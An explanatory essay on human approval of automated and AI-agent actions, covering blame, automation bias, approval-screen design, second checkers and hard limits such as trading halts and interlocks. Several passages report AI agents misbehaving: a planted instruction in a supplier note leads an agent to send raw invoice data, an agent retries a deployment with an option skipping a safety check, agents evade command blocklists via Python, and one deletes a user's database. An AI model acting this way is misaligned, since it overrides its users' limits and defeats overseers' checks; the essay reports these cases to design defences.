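Someone who starts a machine knowing that it may behave unpredictably can still deserve blame for taking that risk, even if the particular defect was a surprise. People judge the owner of a dangerous dog in this way. But this reasoning applies only to those who knew about the risk and had a choice. It also does not single out the approver, because several people set most automated systems in motion. A director bought the fraud software, an engineer switched it on, and the caseworker, who probably knew least about how it might go wrong, confirmed one recommendation.

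*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) identifies a trade-off that makes approval attractive to organisations. In what the paper calls "trivial monitoring", a person can only let the machine's output through or stop it. It is easy to identify afterwards who let it through, but that person had little influence on its content. If the person instead works back and forth with the machine, correcting intermediate steps, they have more chances to catch errors, but it becomes harder to tell whether the person or the machine caused those that remain. A rule that aims for a clear signature may therefore favour the arrangement that gives the signatory the least control.

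### How observers share out blame

If Elish is right, adding a human to an automated system should reduce the blame that falls on the technology. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2020) tested this. Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian, then rated how much the human, the car and its manufacturer were to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. In some stories, one driver, human or machine, was on course to hit the pedestrian and a second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake.

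The second study gave these average ratings, in which a higher number means more blame (the figures for the human come from the study's regression):

| Arrangement | Human | Car and manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives, machine fails to step in | about 73 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, human fails to step in | about 70 | 59.5 |
| Machine drives alone | not reported | 75.6 |

The machine made the same mistake in the second and third rows. When a human supervisor also failed, participants blamed the car and its manufacturer about 16 points less, a reduction of a fifth. They could have given both the human and the machine the maximum, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less. They also rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they did not excuse the machine as less capable. The Florida jury in the Tesla case likewise put more of the fault on the driver than on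 the company.

Other results count against a strong version of Elish's claim. When only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the other would have missed, participants blamed that driver heavily whether it was human or machine. In the first study, a human who had done nothing wrong received a rating of about 20, compared with about 86 for one who had wrongly intervened. Being in the car was therefore not enough to attract most of the blame. In a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, ratings for humans and machines did not differ significantly when both had erred.

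The supervisors in these stories could have swerved, so it may have been fair to blame them. Researchers would have to describe a human who lacked the time or information to act, and see whether participants still blamed that person, to test for a crumple zone directly. Participants also knew exactly who had done what, which newspaper readers seldom know in the first days after an accident.

### The jurors and the radiologists

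A person who overrules a machine can also attract more blame than one who worked without it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered a radiologist more culpable if an AI system had detected the abnormality. Bernstein said that missing an abnormality the AI had detected could be worse for the radiologist than missing it "with no AI in the first place".

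Participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable for missing an abnormality when the AI system had missed it too, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The cases differed only in the AI system's result, while the radiologist's error and the patient's injury were the same.

If other approvers face this pattern, it rewards them for deferring. Suppose an approver thinks a recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong. Let *a* be the chance of blame for approving a wrong recommendation and *d* the chance of blame for rejecting a right one. An approver who wants only to avoid blame will reject it if

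*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *d*, or *p* > *d* ÷ (*a* + *d*)

An approver who cares only about avoiding blame, and is equally likely to be blamed for either mistake, will reject any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that the chance of blame is 50% for accepting a wrong recommendation and 75% for rejecting a right one. The threshold for rejection then rises to 60%, so the approver will accept a recommendation they believe is 55% likely to be wrong. In that case, holding the approver accountable makes the check worse. Few people are so self-interested, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also lists fear of the consequences if the system later proves right as a reason operators do not override it.

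AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors how often the AI system made mistakes reduced the blame on radiologists. This makes sense because a radiologist who dismisses a warning from a system with many false alarms may have acted reasonably.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up study in which 282 people read about a radiologist who worked with AI and reached a wrong conclusion. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, even though the conclusion was the same. A second review may be a sign of real care, but jurors could not see how carefully the radiologist looked. A hospital might therefore protect itself from liability by requiring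 a second review, even if that review catches no errors.

These were individual opinions about short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another before deciding, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose in court.

### How approvers see themselves

An approver who does not feel responsible may not try very hard. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people recruited online to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. They had up to seven seconds each time to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system had disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action was always available in the first nine situations, but every action in the last one led to a crash, so that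 all participants experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

People with one available action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so even one real alternative seemed to preserve the sense of responsibility.

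Much like a typical approver, who sees one proposal, participants in the one-option group could only accept or reject what they were shown. Participants in all groups rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions, so rejection hardly felt like a choice. But rejecting everything could not save the drone, whereas refusing a payment or a deletion usually keeps things as they are. Approvers whose refusal does some good may feel more responsible than these participants did.

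When people felt less responsible, they did not compensate by holding the developer more responsible. The paper is inconsistent about how responsible they held the AI system, with no change reported in the abstract but a significant difference in the results. The total sense of responsibility may therefore have shrunk, leaving a responsibility gap from the operator's point of view. Yet the participants with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI system had chosen for them. Faas and colleagues ask whether a human should have to approve the choice at all if the system is that accurate.

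People can feel less responsible without being less responsible. The participants were also not risking a real drone and knew little about flying one. Still, the result is a warning that an organisation can appoint somebody to take responsibility, and train observers to hold that person responsible, while the person at the screen feels that the machine is in charge.

### When blame is fair

Blame is fair only if a person helped to cause the harm and had enough knowledge and control. For an approver, this means having information about what the action will do, time to examine it, the competence to judge it, and the power to refuse.

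The fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in Paris in April 2019 shows what can happen when the person who must confirm an alarm lacks the information and support to do so. French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to confirm the fire first. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a short message that did not give the fire's exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager, who did not answer at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade.

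The same four needs can be compared across other cases:

| Approver | Information | Time | Competence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorev, before his database was deleted | Could have asked for a list of what would go | No deadline | Knew the tool well enough to teach it | Full |
| The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | Little beyond the software's classification | About one minute | Fully trained, but little practice with false alarms | Could hold fire, at the risk of being hit |
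| Polish job-centre advisers | Output that was hard to assess | Little, because of heavy workloads | Insufficient training | Sometimes forbidden |

Grigorev had what he needed, so it is fair to hold him responsible, as he does himself. Some of the Polish advisers had none of the four, so they deserve almost no blame for a wrong category. The Patriot crew are in between, because they had the authority to wait but almost no way to check.

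The power to refuse is the easiest of the four to grant on paper. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) points out that operators may keep formal responsibility after losing the practical means to interrupt or disagree. Similarly, a caseworker may be allowed to reject any recommendation, but having to write a page of justification for each rejection and none for an approval limits that power in practice.

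Whether a reviewer has enough time is easier to check, because anyone can calculate it from the workload. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours for 600 recommendations, and reading a file properly takes five minutes. He can read 84 files, so at least 516 recommendations, or 86%, will go through without a proper check, however conscientious he is. Whoever set that workload decided not to check them, and should be accountable for that.

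An approver can have all four and still fail. The EDPS and Chiodo and colleagues both cite work by the computer scientist Sarah Sterz and colleagues, who add that overseers need suitable intentions, meaning that they actually try to prevent harm. Safety engineers normally assume that operators do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends assuming that people who run a system act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. This is a sensible starting point for an investigation, but evidence can overturn it, such as evidence that an approver had the file open and chose to watch a film.

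People can also be at fault for lacking the competence or information they needed. An approver who skipped the training cannot use incompetence as an excuse, and a test driver who looks away from the road gives up information the job depends on. Even then, the organisation may still be fully to blame for its own part. For example, a driver's guilt does not reduce that of a manager who knew drivers often looked away and did nothing about it.

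## What makes an approver check properly?

An approver can have the information, time, competence and power to refuse, and still approve an action without checking it. Employers and designers have tried to prevent this by making people answer before they see the machine's advice, warning them about errors, rewording the prompt, letting them practise on failures, holding them to account or adding a colleague. All of these should raise the share of bad actions that approvers catch, but a useful test also has to count the good actions they block.

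### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before accepting advice. Usually, people record their own answer before they see the machine's. They have to look at the evidence to produce an answer, and if the two answers differ, they know that either they or the machine must be wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested an answer and gave reasons, but it was wrong for a quarter of the meals. In two ordinary designs the suggestion appeared at once. Three forcing designs made people answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

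When the suggestion was wrong, people using the ordinary designs picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using the forcing designs. Their accuracy was as follows:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
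| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, but it did not improve results across all the meals, so people must have done slightly worse when the suggestion was right. The averages imply that in those cases they picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. That trade-off is poor for planning meals but could be good for high-leverage actions.

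The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones, which matters where users can switch an approval step off, as many users of Claude Code have done. Forcing may also give less help to people who don't enjoy hard thinking. After wrong suggestions, it raised accuracy on the full two-part choice from 2% to 11% among people who do enjoy it, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that could be chance. On the easier choice of ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts.

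In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students each classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Half the participants saw the system's advice before answering. To test the effect of answering first, the researchers had the others answer, see the advice and then change their answer if they wished. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and zero on the last ten.

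Accuracy fell from 81% in the first of four blocks to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the advice made no difference on average. In the last block, all the advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy was also the share of wrong advice that participants rejected. It was 65% for those who saw the advice first and 52% for those who answered first. The standard error of that gap is about seven points, so on its own the gap could be due to chance, although the change in accuracy over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups. The study provides stronger evidence that answering first didn't help than that it does harm.

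The answer-first group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI system did. This was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and believes the system is right 96% of the time should expect the system to be right in six of every seven disagreements. Answering first let these participants see every disagreement but gave them no reason to think the system was at fault. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

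The two studies don't contradict each other. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs and compared them with designs that showed an explanation immediately. Schlicker and colleagues tested one design with an aid that gave no reasons. In the heart study, the last ten recordings also came with pictures from different recordings, which may itself have confused people.

A forcing step might work better at an approval screen if it asked the person for something they know and the machine could have got wrong. For example, before seeing what an agent plans to delete, a developer could type how many items they expect to lose. If they type 8 and the screen then lists 60, the mismatch is alarming however capable the agent is. Neither experiment tested this kind of step.

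### Warnings and traffic lights

A warning that the machine makes mistakes takes less effort than a forcing step. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether an image contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI system labelled 60 images and got ten wrong, all of them with a 60–40 mix of the two colours. These images were not hard to judge, since people working without the system misjudged only 4% of them.

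| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | Errors when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of the recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | No figure | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI systems can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| | No warning | about 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | The same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
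| | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should stress a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their data support this only weakly, because the difference between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read "80% correct" was not statistically significant at any stage. Students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read no figure, but only in the second half of the images with AI advice.

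With the AI system on, the general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third, which repeated the second. Weighted by size, the two experiments average an error rate of about 24% with the warning and 32% without. A warning may therefore help a little, but the error rate remains far above the 4% for people working alone.

Knowing how often a machine is wrong doesn't help an approver much unless they also know which recommendations to check. In the first experiment, students who had read no figure for the machine's reliability guessed afterwards that 22% of its recommendations were wrong. Their guess was closer to the true figure of 17% than that of either informed group, yet they followed wrong advice most often.

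The warning may also help people avoid repeating the AI system's mistake after they stop using it. In the third experiment, participants went on to classify more images without advice. Those who had used the system without a warning still repeated its mistake on 24% of the relevant images, significantly more than the 6% among those who had never used it. Those who had read the warning did so on 15%, which was not significantly higher than 6%.

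A signal that varies by case can show approvers which recommendations need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

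Doctors with the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the quality of their reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points.

Qazi and colleagues call this a nudge, a small change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. But the lights also gave doctors new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. A doctor could have improved by obeying the light without thinking harder about the patient, which would be automation bias towards a different machine. To test this, researchers would have to show some doctors a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. The published summary also doesn't include the share of inserted errors that the doctors rejected.

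### Describing what an action will do

Some approvers read a prompt carefully and still cannot see the danger, because the prompt shows the action without its consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request gives the user a reason to refuse. The script that players of the browser game most often let through was dangerous in the same way, since only the earlier history revealed what it would do.

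The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
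| All of that, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last screen quoted the user's restriction. Text just above the buttons said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user had to judge whether that broke the restriction.

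Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, so only the difference between them measures the effect of stating the consequence. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval ranged from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so a larger study might find no benefit. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

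The experiment did not test whether a description of consequences can replace the command text, because the last screen also showed the exact action. Replacing it would be risky because the approver would depend entirely on whoever wrote the description, and an agent that has misunderstood its task will describe the action wrongly. Grigorev's agent gave a sensible reason for a command that deleted his database. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by generating the description from a record of what the agent did instead of the agent's own account. But in a separate test, their monitoring software identified only 107 of 120 violations, missing seven and reporting insufficient evidence for six. None of the descriptions that volunteers saw was wrong, so the experiment could not measure how many people would notice a false one.

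People spent about twice as long on the last screen as on the first, so a full statement of consequences suits the few prompts about high-leverage actions.

### Practising on failures

Telling people that a machine can fail may be less persuasive than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 participants in the simulated space capsule, where an automated aid diagnosed faults. All were told that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

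Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked significantly more of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's advice, but they still did not check everything they needed to. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the extra checking also reduced commission errors.

Teaching people about automation bias has had mixed results. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment with 144 students, training that focused on the bias and its errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because trained people can remember to check an instruction they receive, but nothing prompts them to check when the machine gives none.

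In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice still affected doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average of 14 points.

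The effect of one training session may also wear off over months of correct recommendations. An employer can keep the experience of failure fresh by planting errors in ordinary work. Airport security does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards what the picture was. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes doing the same for anyone who approves a machine's output, measuring how often they catch the planted errors and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. It is an opinion piece and reports no trial.

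Research on visual search suggests that planted errors might help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Unlike the browser game, this study isolated the effect of rarity by comparing rare and common targets in the same task. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the misses, largely by making people readier to report a target. That also produces false alarms, so staff in an office that plants errors are likely to refuse more good proposals.

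Planted errors are the most direct way to measure an approver's catch rate, but it takes many of them. If the true catch rate is *c*, the chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row is *c*^*n*. An approver with a catch rate of 90% would catch ten in a row about 35% of the time, and one with a rate of 75% would do so about 6% of the time, so a perfect score on ten errors can't rule out a mediocre approver. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 90%, an employer would need 29 successes in a row, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. At one planted error a week, that takes more than six months per person. Pooling a whole team's results would be faster, but one careless member might not show up in the average.

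The planted errors also have to be harmless when someone approves them. Anthropic did this in its study by changing only the text on the screen. Planted errors must resemble real ones, or staff will learn to spot the tests and miss the real errors.

Training cannot fully make up for a job that wears down the skill it needs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, arguing that long use of these systems weakens the critical thinking that supervision requires, even among experts. They recommend that employers rotate staff, preserve their practical skills and teach them to recognise their own fatigue, and that developers add friction at chosen moments. They draw these remedies from earlier research and have not tested them on agent supervisors. They also worry that, because developers train models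 partly on human feedback, later agents could learn from an approver's careless "yes" that a risky action was acceptable.

### Holding the approver to account

If approvers fail to check because checking takes effort, they might check more when they expect to have to explain themselves. This expectation made no significant difference to the pilots in the 1998 cockpit study. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the idea again in 2000 with students on the simulated flight task, varying what the students were accountable for.

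Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Students who were accountable only for how fast they responded, or for how well they kept the symbol on its moving target, did not see the same benefit. People seem to put their effort into whatever they expect to be asked about.

Many offices hold approvers accountable for how fast they work rather than how well they check. Australia's Robodebt staff had targets for the number of notices they sent, so a reviewer who checked carefully would have looked slow. A manager who praises a team for clearing its queue by noon also makes people accountable for speed, perhaps unintentionally.

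In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision. They should not know which answer the audience prefers. If they know, they tend to give that answer and look for reasons afterwards.

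Managers usually want the work to go through, and approvers often know this. Asking approvers what they checked is safer than judging them by the outcome, because an approver who refused for good reasons can then defend the refusal even if the machine turns out to have been right. The question has to be hard to answer without having looked, such as what the account balance was before the payment. Approvers can tick a box labelled "I have reviewed this" without checking anything, just as the operators Bainbridge described wrote down numbers in logbooks without noticing what they were.

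The students made their errors in a short exercise and expected to discuss their performance afterwards. An employee who approves thousands of actions a year and hears about almost none of them has less reason to expect such a discussion. Randomly reviewing a few approvals each week might bring the employee closer to the students' situation, though Skitka and colleagues did not test this.

### A second approver

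Requiring two people to approve an action is an old safeguard, and the arithmetic behind it looks strong. If each approver misses 20% of errors, it seems that both should miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. But the correct formula is

Share of errors past both = share the first misses × share *of those* that the second also misses

The result is 4% only if the second approver is as likely to catch the errors that the first one missed as any others. That is what independence means here, and there are several ways to lose it:

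| Situation | First approver misses | Second misses, of those | Errors past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Half the errors are obvious, half are hard for anyone | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Both rely on the same misleading screen | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Each relaxes because of the other | 45% | 45% | about 20% |

In the second row, both approvers catch every obvious error and 60% of the hard ones. Each still misses 20% of all errors, but the errors that get past the first approver are all hard, so the second misses 40% of them. Their misses are related, even if they have never met, because some errors are harder to see than others.

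The third row describes the Revlon payment. In the last row, the misses are independent, but each person has become less careful. Two people with catch rates of 55% each give about the same protection as one person with a catch rate of 80%, at twice the cost in wages.

Experiments suggest that pairs lose much of their theoretical advantage. In Skitka and colleagues' flight task, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. A later experiment with professional pilots also found no advantage for crews. These results are not surprising, because crew members who talk to each other and watch the same instruments are not independent.

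In an experiment Dietlind Cymek published in 2018, people monitored a highly reliable automated system, either alone or with a partner who had the same duty. Those with a partner checked the system less and found fewer of its failures, and adding a second person brought no real gain. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to work less hard when others share the task.

A machine partner may have the same effect. In a 2023 study by Cymek and colleagues, 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot missed the last five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked at about the same amount of each board for about the same time, so some of those working after the robot probably looked at a defect without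 noticing it.

The largest body of evidence from real work comes from nursing, because many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked it to fewer errors, and none of the 13 measured whether it reduced harm to patients. In an older trial on hospital wards, errors fell by 29%, from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two, as though the second nurse had caught fewer than a third of the first nurse's errors.

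Many of these double checks were not independent. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the original order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse asks a colleague to confirm that a syringe contains, say, five milligrams. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, almost every check was primed, and primed checks were not associated with fewer errors than a single check. The study recorded too few independent checks to evaluate them.

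A second nurse can catch more errors under favourable conditions. Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency for 43 pairs of nurses. When one nurse did the check, 9% noticed a wrong dose and 54% noticed a wrong vial. When two did it, the figures were 33% and 100%. The difference for the dose could be due to chance, and nurses in a simulation may be more alert than usual. But the results fit the second row of the table above, since double-checking caught every wrong vial, the easier error, and still missed most of the wrong doses.

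An organisation can get more from a second approver by hiding the first decision until the second person has recorded theirs, and by giving the two different evidence. Measuring what share of planted errors each person catches might also reduce loafing. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams reviewed 78 studies of social loafing in 1993 and found that people held back less when others could evaluate their individual work.

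### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people online | Followed wrong advice on the ingredient 48% of the time, against 64% | No gain over all decisions |
| Answering first | Schlicker and colleagues, 48 doctors and medical students | No improvement | People doubted themselves before they doubted the machine |
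| General warning | Vicente and Matute, 363 people with AI advice in two experiments | Errors of about 24%, against 32% | Almost no effect in the second of the two while the AI was on |
| Rating for each case | Qazi and colleagues, 72 doctors | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher | Added a second opinion from other models; no catch rate |
| Stating the consequence | Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers | Unsafe approvals of 24%, against 55% with a short description | Most of the gain came from showing more facts, and decisions took twice as long |
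| Practice on failures | Bahner and colleagues, 24 participants | More checking of the evidence | Too small to establish a fall in errors |
| Planted errors | Wolfe and colleagues' visual search experiments | Fewer misses after bursts of frequent targets | More false alarms; no trial with people approving actions |
| Accountability | Skitka and colleagues, students in a flight task | Fewer errors when accountable for accuracy or overall performance | No significant effect on pilots in an earlier study |
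| Second approver | Koyama and colleagues' review of 13 nursing studies | Insufficient evidence of fewer errors | The second check is seldom independent |

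## How can a system limit the damage of one keystroke?

Warnings, training and second approvers work by getting people to check more carefully, but people still miss many bad actions. A system can also limit the damage when nobody notices the mistake. It can refuse actions above a certain size, withhold permission to take them, slow them down or keep a way to reverse them. Each of these safeguards sometimes interferes with legitimate work, so people under pressure look for ways around it.

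### Size limits and automatic halts

A size limit is a hard block on any action that exceeds a figure set in advance. The limit on Citigroup's New York desk would have cancelled the London trader's basket whatever the trader believed. But a limit on each order does not stop an error made up of many small orders, like the one at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American-listed shares.

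The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, described what happened at Knight in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The firm had written new code for its router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that the function used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not test Power Peg afterwards.

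A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. On August 1, 2012, the switch turned on Power Peg on that server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

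The average trade was for about 100 shares, so only a limit on the total could have caught the error. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

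An automatic halt would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by about $148 million a minute on average. At that rate the account would have passed $2 million in about one second. Even a much looser limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which would have been $7 million at that limit. These figures are rough because the trades did not arrive evenly, and fewer trades would have moved prices less.

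A halt also limits damage before anyone understands the fault. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

American rules already required a control of this kind. Rule 15c3-5, set out in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to have controls designed to stop an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also stop orders of abnormal price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

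Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the accident. The firm's reviewers had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

Halting trading by mistake can do harm. Knight's router carried at least 1% of all trading in American-listed shares, so stopping it unnecessarily would have left many customers unable to trade. To avoid such halts, firms raise their limits on busy days, and a temporary increase can become permanent. *Market Access*, a report by FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, found that some firms had no procedures for approving changes during the day or for returning temporary limits to their old values. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes other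 firms that exempted whole types of order from their checks. Citigroup's traders likewise changed a limit without approval. If raised limits expired at the end of the day, nobody would have to remember to lower them.

### Interlocks and narrow permissions

An interlock makes an action impossible until some condition holds. For example, a car with an automatic gearbox will not leave "park" until the driver presses the brake. The Therac-20, a radiation machine, had hardware interlocks that stopped an unsafe beam. For its successor, the Therac-25, the maker relied mainly on software. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the Therac-25 overdoses, reported in 1993 that the Therac-20 had a similar software error, but there it only blew fuses.

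Software can have interlocks too. When deletion protection is turned on, Amazon's database service rejects any request to delete the database, so a command like Grigorev's would have ended in an error message. Anyone who wants to delete the database has to turn the setting off first, and that extra step gives them a chance to reconsider.

An AI agent may take that extra step itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a safety check stopped an agent's deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The account that proposes an action therefore needs permissions narrow enough that it cannot also bypass the interlock.

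Interlocks can also block people who need to act fast. Hospitals' medicine cabinets have an override for this reason, but when nurses use it every day, its use is no longer a sign that something unusual is happening. Taking vecuronium off the override list, as Vanderbilt did, could delay treatment for other patients, because doctors also use the drug when they urgently need to insert a breathing tube.

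Coding agents usually run with all the permissions of the person who started them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. The reports show how protections fail, but not how often agents cause damage, because people seldom report sessions that went well.

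Blocking dangerous commands by name is a common protection, but it fails because other commands can have the same effect. If a filter blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, an agent can delete the file with a line of Python. In 77 of the 290 reports, shell commands provided a way around restrictions on the agent's built-in tools. Zhong and colleagues therefore put the restriction on the file itself in YoloFS, their experimental file system for agents. A rule against reading a password file then applies to every program that tries to open it.

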